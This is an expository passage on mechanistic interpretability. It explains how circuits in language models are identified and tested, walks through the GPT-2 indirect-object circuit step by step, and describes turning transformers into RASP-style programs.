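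Different circuits can also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models in the Pythia family. In their task, a run of words appears twice, and the model has to supply the word that followed it the first time. The circuits for rare words differed from those for common words, but repeated searches on words of similar frequency also gave different circuits. Connections that the search had selected for only one frequency group also helped with the others. In the four larger models, the connections that most groups shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method can detect a real difference. When Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to apply two distinct rules, it found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

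Makou and colleagues also found that testing a list of components can give overly favourable results. In these tests, researchers usually keep every outgoing connection of the listed components. When Makou's team kept only the connections the search had selected, accuracy was up to 85 percentage points lower.

Mahale considered whether the conflicting circuits in GPT-2 might likewise be versions of one mechanism. This seems unlikely, because one circuit's success on a sentence barely helped predict another's. So when two lists differ, the procedures may differ too, or the search may have picked different connections that do the same job. Further experiments are needed to tell which.

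### What a list is good for

A list is still useful. According to *Implementational Mode*, there is "nothing lesser" about one, and researchers established many of the field's most important findings as lists before they worked out what the parts did. A list also reduces the number of connections to study. GPT-2 small has 32,491 by Mahale's count, so a circuit of 1,158 contains less than 4% of them. Jonas and Kording thought even their lesions could have been more meaningful if the processor had repeated one arithmetic operation at every step instead of running a whole game. Researchers can get closer to that simpler case in language models by choosing their prompts carefully.

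Lists of active components can also guide edits, since an editor may need to know only where to intervene, not the whole procedure. Barez and colleagues describe two methods, ROME and MEMIT, for changing a fact that a model has stored. Both locate the MLP layers that most affect the fact's recall and then update the weights there. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports using similar techniques on models that handle both images and text. The aim was to choose which layers to alter so that the model forgets particular people and little else.

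The layers with the largest effect on recall are not always the best ones to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares each layer's effect on recall with the success of edits there, in two models that fill in blanks rather than write from left to right. The correlation across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in later layers even though the effect on recall had declined. A successful edit also does not prove that the behaviour is located where the edit was made. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) gives an example in which the evidence from editing looks as strong as it could be, yet the claim about location is wrong.

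### When a name can stand for an operation

Some lists contain more than locations, because the names in them are shorthand for operations. A "previous-token head" attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token to the current position. An "induction head" finds an earlier position that holds such a copy of the current token, and raises the score of the token at that position. Together they can continue a repeated sequence such as A B C A B. The previous-token head has left a copy of B at the position of C, so when the model reaches the second B, the induction head finds that copy and predicts C. Elhage and colleagues found this pair in a transformer with two attention layers. A programmer who knows the definitions could code the procedure from the two names.

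The shorthand is acceptable if the name has a fixed definition, covering what the head reads, what it writes and where, and if someone has confirmed by testing that this particular head fits that definition on the inputs in question.

Names in the literature do not always meet this standard. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) objects that researchers typically choose a task, find the heads that matter to it and name them after the task or their pattern of behaviour, although one head may do several things. A name may also depend on the measure used to assign it. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) uses its own scores to recheck the names that earlier researchers gave to heads in GPT-2 small. All three previous-token heads kept their name, but only two of the four induction heads did.

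*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) shows how testing components can reveal effects that their name does not describe. In one experiment, Gemma-2 9B continues a pattern of examples in which every sum is one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3. Ablating the model's previous-token heads almost completely restored ordinary addition, which fits the idea that these heads help carry the pattern forward from the examples. But each head contributed something different, and together they unexpectedly also raised the score of the answer one below the true sum. An explanation that calls them "previous-token heads" should therefore mention this effect or use the name only to describe where they attend.

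## Stating each step: the circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes a sentence with the right person's name. The paper is one of the most thoroughly studied attempts to get from named attention heads to a stated procedure. The model was released in 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so the work is dated, but other researchers have rechecked it so often that we can see which of its claims were precise enough to test.

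### The task and the stated procedure

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small tends to continue with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives something. Every sentence names two people and then mentions one of them again as the giver, and the answer is the other person. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates filled with common first names, places and objects, and used both orders of the two names.

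The paper's main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. But the right name's average probability was only 49%, and most of the rest went to words that were neither name. The behaviour to explain is therefore that the model ranks the right name above the repeated one, which is weaker than reliably producing the right name.

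Wang and colleagues stated a procedure that is sufficient for the task:

1. Identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the remaining name (Mary).

"Interpretability in the Wild" claimed that 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form a circuit that identifies indirect objects. It sorted these heads into seven classes according to each head's function.

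### How path patching works

If a researcher ablates a head, everything downstream of it can change, so the result does not show which later component was using its output. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to find out. Suppose the question is whether head 8.6 (head 6 of layer 8, counting from zero) affects where head 9.9 attends. The experiment goes like this:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Emma gave a drink to". Save the output of every head in both runs.
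2. Run the original sentence again, but hold every head at its saved output. The exception is 8.6, which gets its output from the copy.
3. Let the MLP layers recompute as usual, and save the query that 9.9 would now form. With all other heads held fixed, any change in this query must come from 8.6, either directly or by way of an MLP layer.
4. Run the original sentence one last time with the saved query in 9.9, and let everything after that point run normally.
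5. Compare the logit difference with that of the untouched model.

No name occurs twice in the copy, so head 8.6's output there carries no information about which name was repeated. If the logit difference falls, the path from head 8.6 to the query of head 9.9 normally carries something the task needs. The receiver can also be a head's keys or values, a group of heads, or the final logits. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

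### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

They started at the output and worked backwards. When they patched each head's direct path to the logits, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 reduced the logit difference, so these heads normally favour the right name, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 increased it.

At the final position, where the model makes its prediction, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend mostly to the right name, with an average weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, and called them name movers. To test this, they took the vector at a name, just after the first MLP layer, and passed it through a head's W_V and W_O matrices as if the head attended only to that name. They then converted the result into logits and checked whether the name was among the top five. A head's copy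 score is the share of names that pass. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%. The test covers names in general, so it supports a rule ("raise the logit of the name attended to") and not just a description of where the heads attend. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 scored 98% when the sign of the output was reversed, against 12% for an average head. They lower the logits of the names they attend to, and are called negative name movers.

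Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". In GPT-2, information only moves forwards through the text, so the vector at "Mary" cannot encode that John will be mentioned again. They therefore looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, and found 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four at once moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". They named these heads S-inhibition heads because they reduce attention to the subject of the second clause. The heads attend from the final position to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51.

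To learn what these heads write, the researchers took their outputs from altered sentences and inserted them into the original run. They identified two signals. The token signal carries the name to avoid, and the position signal carries the place to avoid. The resulting logit difference was approximately

2.31 · P + 0.99 · T

where P is 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it points to the other name's place, and T is 1, 0 or −1 if the token signal carries the original name, an unrelated name or the other name. The mean error was 7% of the normal logit difference. Position matters more than twice as much as the name itself.

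The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" but write information about the position of the first, so an earlier head must have moved that information there. Path patching to their values picked out four heads. Two are duplicate-token heads (0.1 and 3.0), which attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two are induction heads (5.5 and 6.9), which attend to "went", the word after the first "John", with the help of previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11. When Wang and colleagues altered only the position information in the output of these duplicate-token and induction heads, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Altering the names but keeping the positions had less than 8% of that effect. Three more heads of the same two kinds (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) influence the S-inhibition heads' keys, and so help determine where they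 attend.

The evidence for the early heads is weaker than the evidence for the name movers. On sequences of random tokens, heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most strongly to an earlier copy of the current token. But Wang and colleagues did not examine the weights to confirm that these heads compare tokens or copy a position, and said a full validation would need both checks.

They also tested the circuit as a whole by mean-ablating every head outside it. They took the averages over sentences with three unrelated names, because averages over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

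### The same circuit written four ways

The circuit consists of attention heads 0.1, 0.10, 2.2, 3.0, 4.11, 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.0, 9.6, 9.7, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.7, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 and 11.10. A reader can use this list to ablate the heads, but not to predict whether the model will answer "Mary" or "John".

A wiring diagram adds which head uses the output of which, and whether it does so through its queries, keys or values:

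- 2.2 and 4.11 → keys of 5.5 and 6.9
- 0.1, 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 → values of 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10
- 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 → keys of 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10
- 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 → queries of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0
- 9.6, 9.9, 10.0, 10.7, 11.10 and eight backup heads → logits

The diagram already shows part of the procedure, since queries affect only where a head attends. But it uses the same arrow to connect heads 9.9 and 10.7 to the logits, although 9.9 raises the logit of the name it attends to and 10.7 lowers it.

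Labelling the heads by role gives the reader a rough idea of every step. Previous-token heads copy each word one place forward, duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads suppress it, name movers copy the other name, and negative name movers oppose the name movers. Backup name movers take over if the name movers are disabled. However, "detect" and "suppress" do not specify what one head passes to the next.

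The fourth version gives the type of every input and output. The example sentence has 14 tokens, counting the comma, with "Mary" at position 2, "John" at positions 4 and 10, and the prediction made at position 14.

| Step and heads | Reads | Rule | Writes | Read by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record the previous word (2.2, 4.11) | The token at position i − 1 | Copy it to position i | A token: "John", at position 5 | Keys of 5.5 and 6.9 |
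| Find the earlier mention (0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9) | The current token, and earlier tokens or their copies | Find the earlier position p of the same token | A position: p = 4, at position 10 | Values of the S-inhibition heads |
| Bring the result to the end (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | p and the repeated token s | Copy both to the final position | A position and a token: p = 4 and s = "John", at position 14 | Queries of the name movers |
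| Choose where to attend (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | p, s and the earlier names | Attend to names, but less to position p and less to any occurrence of s | Attention weights, largest at position 2 | The copying step of the same heads |
| Copy the name (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | The attention weights and the names | Raise each name's logit in proportion to the attention on it | Logits, with "Mary" ahead of "John" | The model's output |

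A programmer could write most of a program from this table but would have to guess in places. One of the 15 templates gives sentences like "When John and Mary got a drink at the store, John decided to give the drink to". "Drink" also occurs twice here, so the second step should detect that repetition too. The table doesn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and not the second "drink", and Wang and colleagues listed these heads' attention patterns among the things they did not understand.

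The table also only partly fits the three-step summary. The first step is to identify all the names, and Wang and colleagues matched the duplicate-token heads to it. But those heads find repeated words of any kind, and no head in the circuit produces a list of names. The second step removes the repeated name, whereas the S-inhibition heads only reduce the attention it gets.

### What does an S-inhibition head write?

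The label "S-inhibition" has already led to a mistake. The Mechanistic Validity page on algorithmic claims uses this circuit as a cautionary example. After rejecting a version that only lists the classes of head in layer order, it offers a "correct version", in which S-inhibition heads suppress the repeated name's contribution to the logits by "writing a negative direction aligned with that name's unembedding vector". (A name's unembedding vector is the direction in the residual stream that raises its logit.)

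This version does specify an operation, but it's the wrong one. According to Wang and colleagues, the heads change the name movers' queries, and so where the name movers attend. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes the signal the same way, as "do not attend to this position / this token identity". Both versions fit the label, and both imply that ablating the heads hurts performance. They predict different results from more specific experiments:

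| Experiment on the four S-inhibition heads | If they write against "John" in the logits | If they change the name movers' queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch their direct path to the logits | The lead of "Mary" falls sharply | Little change | Only heads in layers 9 to 11 had large effects |
| Patch their path to the name movers' queries | Little change | The lead falls and attention moves to the first "John" | The lead fell and attention moved |
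| Insert their output from "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Little change, since "John" is still the repeated name | "John" overtakes "Mary", since the position signal now points to Mary's place | The logit difference went from 3.55 to −0.99 |
| Insert their output from a sentence with other names in the same places | The lead falls sharply, since the output no longer opposes "John" | Much of the lead remains | The logit difference was 2.45 |

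The swapped sentence is the clearest test. It repeats the same name as before, so heads that directly suppressed "John" would still have favoured "Mary", but the model switched to the wrong answer. A small direct effect on the logits remains possible, because Wang and colleagues noticed one from S-inhibition heads after knocking out the name movers, but it cannot be the main route.

Some heads in the circuit, the negative name movers, do write in the direction opposite a name's unembedding vector, but on this task they mostly lower the correct name's logit. Errors like this can spread easily because language models may recite published circuits from memory, as Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*.

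### The position signal

Wang and colleagues did not know what the position signal was, but they expected it to be mostly the distance between the two mentions of the repeated name, because adding text before the sentence had no effect on it. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to break activations down into features, then ablated the features in layer 5 one at a time. The three that mattered most all responded to repeated words whose earlier mention had come just before or just after "and", which is a simpler signal than distance.

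They then tested this without the autoencoders, by replacing the attention output of layers 5 and 6 at the second mention of the name with the output from other sentences. These sentences had different names and extra text at the start and between the two mentions, but the repeated name was still on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, measured against zero ablation. When the replacement sentence differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", the model kept 43%. Other substitutes for "and" gave between 29% ("including") and 68% ("plus"), so the signal also responds to words other than "and".

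This changes the type of the variable p in the procedure. At least in sentences like these, p has two values, "before and" and "after and", rather than being a position number. The rule that uses p also depends on the order of the names. If the repeated name came after "and", as in "Mary and John", the S-inhibition heads make the name movers attend less to the name after "and". If it came before, as in "John and Mary", they make the name movers attend more to the name after "and", which is the right answer, so they partly boost the indirect object instead of inhibiting the subject. Kissane and colleagues worked this out for one path, from layer 5 through 8.6 to 9.9, where eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in attention scores. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) also reports that the feature-level circuits for the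 two orders differ, although they agree closely with the circuit of heads.

### Negative name movers and backup heads

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers help the model hedge its bets. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) stated a rule for one of them, head 10.7. If earlier layers predict a word that has appeared in the text, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues removed everything from the head's output except this mechanism and found that it accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text. The head therefore isn't specific to names. On the indirect-object task, it lowers the logit of "Mary" because the name movers have just raised it.

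Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they knocked out all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. They chose eight of these with an effect above 2%, a threshold they called arbitrary, and named them backup name movers. These heads behave in several different ways in the intact model. Four act much like name movers, 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names, 11.2 attends more to the first mention of the repeated name, and 9.7 attends to the second mention and lowers that name's logit.

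Later work suggests that the compensation comes from how these heads ordinarily respond to the name movers, not from a mechanism that detects damage and switches on the backup heads. McDougall and colleagues found that backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, so they attend to it more when the name movers are ablated. The negative heads attend more to a name the name movers are copying and suppress it, so they stop lowering the right name's logit when the name movers are ablated. This accounted for 39% of the compensation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds similar effects beyond this task and illustrates the arithmetic. If one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

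Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested directly whether the heads switch on. They weakened the signal in name movers 9.6 and 9.9 by degrees, from its normal value to the value it has when the names trade places, and measured what each head in layers 10 and 11 contributed. A head that switches on should stay flat and then rise. For seven of the ten circuit heads they tested there, the contribution instead rose in a roughly straight line from the start. The steepest line by far belonged to 10.7. Among the backup heads, 10.2, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9 followed a line, while 10.1 and 10.6 did not measurably respond. (The table in the paper also counts 11.6 as a backup head, though it isn't one of the eight that Wang and colleagues named.)

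A program based on these results would need backup heads that always run and whose output depends on what the name movers wrote, rather than an instruction like "if the name movers fail, call the backup heads". Part of that dependence is still unclear. McDougall and colleagues found that the backup heads mostly do not respond to the name's unembedding direction, so they must be responding to something else in the name movers' output.

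### MLP layers and other sentences

The stated procedure has no role for MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left running in their main experiments. Knocking out the first one alone makes the model prefer the wrong name. The other eleven seem dispensable one at a time, but knocking them all out together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. McDougall and colleagues treat the first MLP layer as part of the step that turns tokens into vectors, and the copy score does much the same by starting from the vector after that layer. This is a reasonable account of the first layer, but it leaves the others unexplained. The set of heads may also be incomplete, since Wang and colleagues found combinations whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, leaving their logit differences as much as 3.09 apart.

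All 15 templates join two names with "and" and then repeat one of them. A natural extension is to repeat both, for example by putting a short sentence about Mary between the opening and the part where John gives something away. The three-step procedure then removes both names and has nothing left to output. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23% of such sentences, up from 0.7%. Mentioning the giver again instead did no harm, so the circuit had correctly pointed to a weakness. But the model still got most of the sentences that repeated both names right. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, confirmed this with an average logit difference of 2.12 on similar sentences, and the circuit run alone did even better than the model. The version in which attention shifts by degrees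 fits this result better than the one in which names disappear. But it does not specify how much each signal shifts attention when both names are repeated, so it makes no definite prediction either.

The object in the sentence can also affect whether GPT-2 small produces the right name. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave the model 300 sentences of the usual kind and counted a failure whenever the first word it generated was not the right name. It failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. This is consistent with the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported, because a model can give "Mary" a higher probability than "John" and still continue with some other word. Explaining why "Mary" gets the higher probability therefore does not cover everything needed to produce the name, and describing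 the behaviour as "completes the sentence with the indirect object" claims too much.

The 2022 claim covered one small model, but the main flow of information appears to be more general. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, studied the same task in six models with up to 32 billion parameters. In each model, a small set of directions at the repeated name and another at the final position carried most of what the task needs, and reversing either set alone nearly always reversed the answer. When Schiffman swapped the state at the repeated name, a linear map fitted to undisturbed runs predicted 61% to 87% of the resulting change in the state at the final position. This matches the step in which S-inhibition heads bring information from the second "John" to the end of the sentence. It does not show that the larger models follow the same rules when they produce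 that information or use it to choose a name.

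## Writing the explanation as a program that runs

A programmer implementing the table of typed steps for GPT-2 small would have to guess at several details. Gaps like these are easier to notice when writing code than when writing prose. For example, coding the rule that the name movers attend less to the repeated name requires deciding how much less.

A program stops with an error when it reaches an undefined quantity, so running an explanation as code is a strict test of its precision. An author can still get the program to run by making up a missing number, or by calling a function with a descriptive name, such as find_repeated_name, that contains only a block of trained weights. The test is therefore informative only if the programmer works from the explanation alone and the explanation states what every function does. Passing under those conditions shows that the explanation is complete,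 but does not show that the network works that way.

### RASP and Tracr

A general-purpose language such as Python can express procedures that no transformer could carry out in one pass. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a language with a transformer's own restrictions, called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). A RASP program starts with two sequences, the input tokens and their positions, and builds new sequences of the same length from them. It has three main operations:

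- **Select** takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a yes-or-no test. For each query position, it marks the key positions that pass the test.
- **Aggregate** averages the values at the marked positions.
- **Element-wise operations** compute something at each position separately, such as adding 2 to every entry.

Suppose a program has to decide whether at least half the letters of "banana" are a's. An element-wise operation turns the word into 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Select marks every position for every query, so aggregate gives an average of 0.5 at each position. A second element-wise operation checks whether this average is at least 0.5 and returns "yes". To reverse a word, select can use a different test that marks, for each position, only the position equally far from the other end. Aggregating the letters then turns "hey" into "yeh".

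Select and aggregate together correspond roughly to an attention head, element-wise operations to an MLP layer, and the sequences to the contents of the residual stream. Like a transformer, RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, so a programmer could not use such a loop to add by counting up. A finished program shows how many layers and heads are enough for its task.

*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into working transformers. Researchers know which program each compiled network runs, so they can check whether their methods recover it. Several teams have since recovered programs from Tracr's networks, but those networks were built to mirror RASP, whereas ordinary trained networks are not compiled from a program.

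A RASP program that solves a task need not be the one a trained network uses. Weiss and colleagues wrote a program that counts, for each token, how many different tokens occur as often as it does. They trained a transformer to give the right outputs and copy the program's attention patterns, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. Transformers that weren't trained to copy the attention patterns only occasionally arrived at the RASP solution. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that for reversing a string, the trained model's attention only partly matched the program's.

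### Rewriting the weights as code

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked in the opposite direction, from a trained transformer to a program, which they call decompilation. Their version of RASP, D-RASP, replaces yes-or-no selection with numerical scores and softmax, as in a real attention head. It also has a "project" operation that turns a variable into logits.

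The first stage rewrites the whole network without trying to simplify it. In a GPT-2-style model, the vector at position i starts as

x_i = E·t_i + P·p_i

Here t_i is a list with a 1 for the current token and 0 for every other token, and p_i does the same for the position. E and P hold the vectors that the model has learned for tokens and positions. An attention head scores the match between positions i and j as x_iᵀ M x_j, where M combines W_Q and W_K. Multiplying this out gives four terms:

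t_iᵀ(EᵀME)t_j + t_iᵀ(EᵀMP)p_j + p_iᵀ(PᵀME)t_j + p_iᵀ(PᵀMP)p_j

Each term becomes a select line in the program. The matrix EᵀME has a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary, so a reader can look up how strongly a "5" attends to a "2". The rows and columns of M correspond to entries in the residual stream, which usually have no individual meaning. Repeating the expansion for later layers gives a program with the same outputs as the network.

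This is exact only under one assumption. Before passing a vector to a layer, GPT-2-style models rescale it by the spread of its entries, a step called layer normalisation. The scale differs from one vector to the next, so no fixed matrix can reproduce this step. Huang and colleagues replace the scale with a constant and assume that this barely changes the outputs. The method fails for some models because this assumption is false for them.

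The exact program is precise and it runs, but it can be too long for anyone to learn much from reading it. For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, a model with one layer of four heads becomes 56 lines of code, while a model with four layers of four heads becomes 16,201,616. The larger program starts with two variables, and each layer multiplies their number by ten. Each of the four heads adds its own version of every existing variable, giving five times as many, and the MLP step then doubles the total. By the last layer there are 2,000 variables, and each head needs a select line for every pairing of them, which comes to 16 million lines across the four heads.

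### Pruning and simplifying

The second stage removes the parts the program does not need. Huang and colleagues attach a trainable gate to each connection and replace the output of a closed gate with the same constant for every input. Training penalises both open gates and any difference between the output probabilities of the pruned program and those of the original model. They prune whole components first, then individual paths, then individual pairings of query and key, so they never have to write out the full program.

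They next try to replace the learned matrices and functions with simple ones from a hand-written library, which they call primitives. Examples include "key equals query" and "key is one position before query". For MLP layers, the library includes a function that replaces the largest entry of a list with 1 and the others with 0. If no primitive works for a matrix, they push its entries towards zero and whole numbers to make it easier to read. If none works for an MLP function, they examine which inputs lead to which outputs.

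Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the decompiled program makes the same prediction as the model at every position that counted in training. Huang and colleagues consider a decompilation successful if this reaches 90%, a threshold they say they chose by common sense. A program that fixed the model's mistakes would therefore score lower than one that repeated them.

After pruning, both programs for the most frequent letter have three lines. The first calculates each token's share of the string, the second turns the shares into logits while ignoring special markers, and the third converts the logits into probabilities. The four-layer model therefore follows the same short procedure as the one-layer model, although its exact program is far longer.

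### Which models could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained small models from scratch, each on a single task. The models had one to four layers and used vectors of up to 256 numbers. They were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150. A model "length-generalises" if it still works on the longer inputs. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that transformers length-generalise on tasks with short RASP programs, but nobody had shown that the trained models run such programs.

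| | Tasks | Tasks with a length-generalising model | Of these, decompiled | Other tasks decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 11 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 | 0 |

The algorithmic tasks include sorting, counting and several kinds of copying. The three that failed were binary addition, deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s, and copying strings of repeated symbols. A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule, such as strings of correctly nested brackets. The models for formal languages had to list every symbol that could legally come next.

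For the five length-generalising languages where decompilation failed, the layer normalisation mattered too much to replace with a constant. One of these was the language of brackets nested at most three deep, although decompilation worked for depths of two, four and twelve. Failure may therefore depend more on the particular model than on the task.

Decompilation could also fail only because a model relies on layer normalisation. To check this, Huang and colleagues pruned the failed models with their original normalisation in place, and most still needed a large share of their connections. They also tried decompiling six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, this time considering only short inputs. They succeeded with three. The other three gave the right answers in a way that the method could not simplify.

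The link between generalising and being decompilable is less consistent across models trained from different random starting weights. Of ten models that solved three interleaved majority votes, two could be decompiled, although none generalised to longer inputs. All ten models that copied strings that had no repeated pairs of symbols generalised to longer inputs, but only seven could be decompiled.

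This experiment also shows an advantage of programs over wiring diagrams. All ten models for finding the most frequent letter could be decompiled, and they all gave the same program, even though their pruned connections formed seven different graphs. A D-RASP program does not depend on which head or layer carries out a step, so it can reveal that two different circuits do the same thing. Different graphs did not always give the same program, however. The seven decompiled models for copying strings without repeats had three graphs and three programs.

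### The copying program, step by step

The model for copying strings without repeats has two layers with one attention head each. It receives a start marker, a string of different numbers and a divider, and must then write out the string and finish with an end marker. Slightly simplified, the program is:

```
s1 = select(query = position, key = position,
            rule: key is one less than query)
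a1 = aggregate(s1, token)
s2 = select(query = token, key = a1,
            rule: key equals query; the divider looks for "start")
a2 = aggregate(s2, token)
output = the number in a2, or the end marker if there is none
```

The variable a1 holds the token just before each position. The second select line looks for a position whose a1 matches the current token, meaning a place that comes right after an earlier copy of that token. The variable a2 then holds the token found there. For the string 5 2 8, the variables take these values:

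| Position | Token | a1 | Positions that s2 selects | a2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | start | | | |
| 1 | 5 | start | | | |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | | | |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | | | |
| 4 | divider | 8 | 0 and 1 | start and 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | divider | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 2 | 4 | divider | end |

The blank cells are for positions before the model has to produce anything. Position 0 has no earlier token, so its a1 is its own token, "start". At the divider, the program finds "start" in a1 at positions 0 and 1, and the output step ignores markers and writes 5. That 5 becomes the token at position 5. The program then finds a 5 in a1 at position 2 and writes the token there, which is 2. It gets from 2 to 8 in the same way. At position 7, where the token is 8, the only match is at the divider. The output step ignores the divider too, so a small constant bias toward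 the end marker makes the program write that marker.

This is the induction-head procedure. The first select and aggregate pair is a previous-token head, and the second is an induction head. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn* (2023) already included a hand-written program for copying strings without repeats, and Huang and colleagues found the mechanism it proposed in a trained model's weights. Every operation in their program is a primitive, so someone else could implement it without using those weights.

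The program agreed with the model on only 94% of test inputs, even though the program copied essentially every string correctly and the model was right at least 99% of the time. Two procedures this accurate should agree more often, so agreement and accuracy may not have been measured on exactly the same outputs.

A circuit that treats each position as a separate node would differ for each string length. For the string 5 2 8, it would include a connection from position 2 to position 5. A string of 100 numbers would need many more connections, and since any number can appear anywhere, a circuit that covered all such strings would connect the output to nearly every earlier position. The program replaces these connections with one rule. A circuit made of whole heads doesn't change with string length, but somebody still has to work out the rule each head follows.

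A reader can also use the program to predict behaviour outside the stated range of inputs. Given 5 2 5 8, the program would find two positions that follow a 5. The variable a2 would be half 2 and half 8, and the output would be a tie. Running the trained model on strings like this would be a useful check, since a model that copied them correctly must be doing more than the program does.

### Lines that run without a full explanation

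Few of the other programs are this complete. Across all the programs that Huang and colleagues printed, primitives replaced 34% of select operations, 30% of project operations and 19% of MLP operations. The remaining operations still use learned matrices or functions.

Some of these are easy to read. For example, the program for a model that counts from 12 to 16 contains a learned table that maps each number to the next. A reader can state this rule completely, even though the library had no primitive for it.

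MLP functions take more interpretation. The program for brackets nested at most four deep first calculates what share of the string so far consists of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. An MLP function then decides which symbols may come next. Huang and colleagues worked out its rule from sample inputs:

- An opening bracket is allowed if fewer than four brackets are still open.
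- A closing bracket is allowed if at least one is open.
- The string may end if none is open.

There is always exactly one start marker, so the function can use its share to convert the other shares into counts. A programmer could implement this rule directly, but the extracted program still contains the MLP function, so someone would need to run the new version to confirm that it matches.

The sorting program is less complete. At each step, its attention favours numbers slightly larger than the one just written, and an MLP function then picks the strongest candidate. For the input 10 15 4 9, the program writes 4 and then attends most to 9. "Favours slightly larger numbers" is a good summary, but it leaves out the learned table of scores that the program relies on, so a programmer working only from the summary would have to choose how quickly the scores fall as the numbers get larger.

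Simplifying a program can also make it less accurate. For two of the printed programs, match accuracy with the model was above 90% after pruning but dropped to 80% and 86% after the primitives were added. For both tasks, another model gave a simplified program that stayed above 90%. Anyone quoting a match accuracy should therefore say whether it is for the readable program or the earlier pruned one.

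Huang and colleagues think a short RASP program is unlikely to express a whole language model, since such a model learns grammar, facts about the world and many different tasks. A language model may still contain short programs for particular tasks, as induction heads in real language models suggest, but Huang and colleagues have not yet tried to extract programs from such models.

### Python programs for attention heads

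Another approach works on larger models by explaining much less of each one. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write Python functions that predict where attention heads attend. They recorded each head's attention on simple children's stories and gave Claude a summary. Claude then wrote a function that takes a sentence and returns a table of attention weights, and had one chance to revise it after seeing where the predictions had been best and worst. The whole library of functions cost about $150 to produce.

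To score a function, Hayes and colleagues compared its attention weights with the head's:

overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

Here A is the head's weight for a pair of tokens, Â is the function's weight for the same pair, and the sums run over all pairs. If a head splits its attention 0.8 to 0.2 between two tokens and the function puts all its weight on the first, the overlap is 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%.

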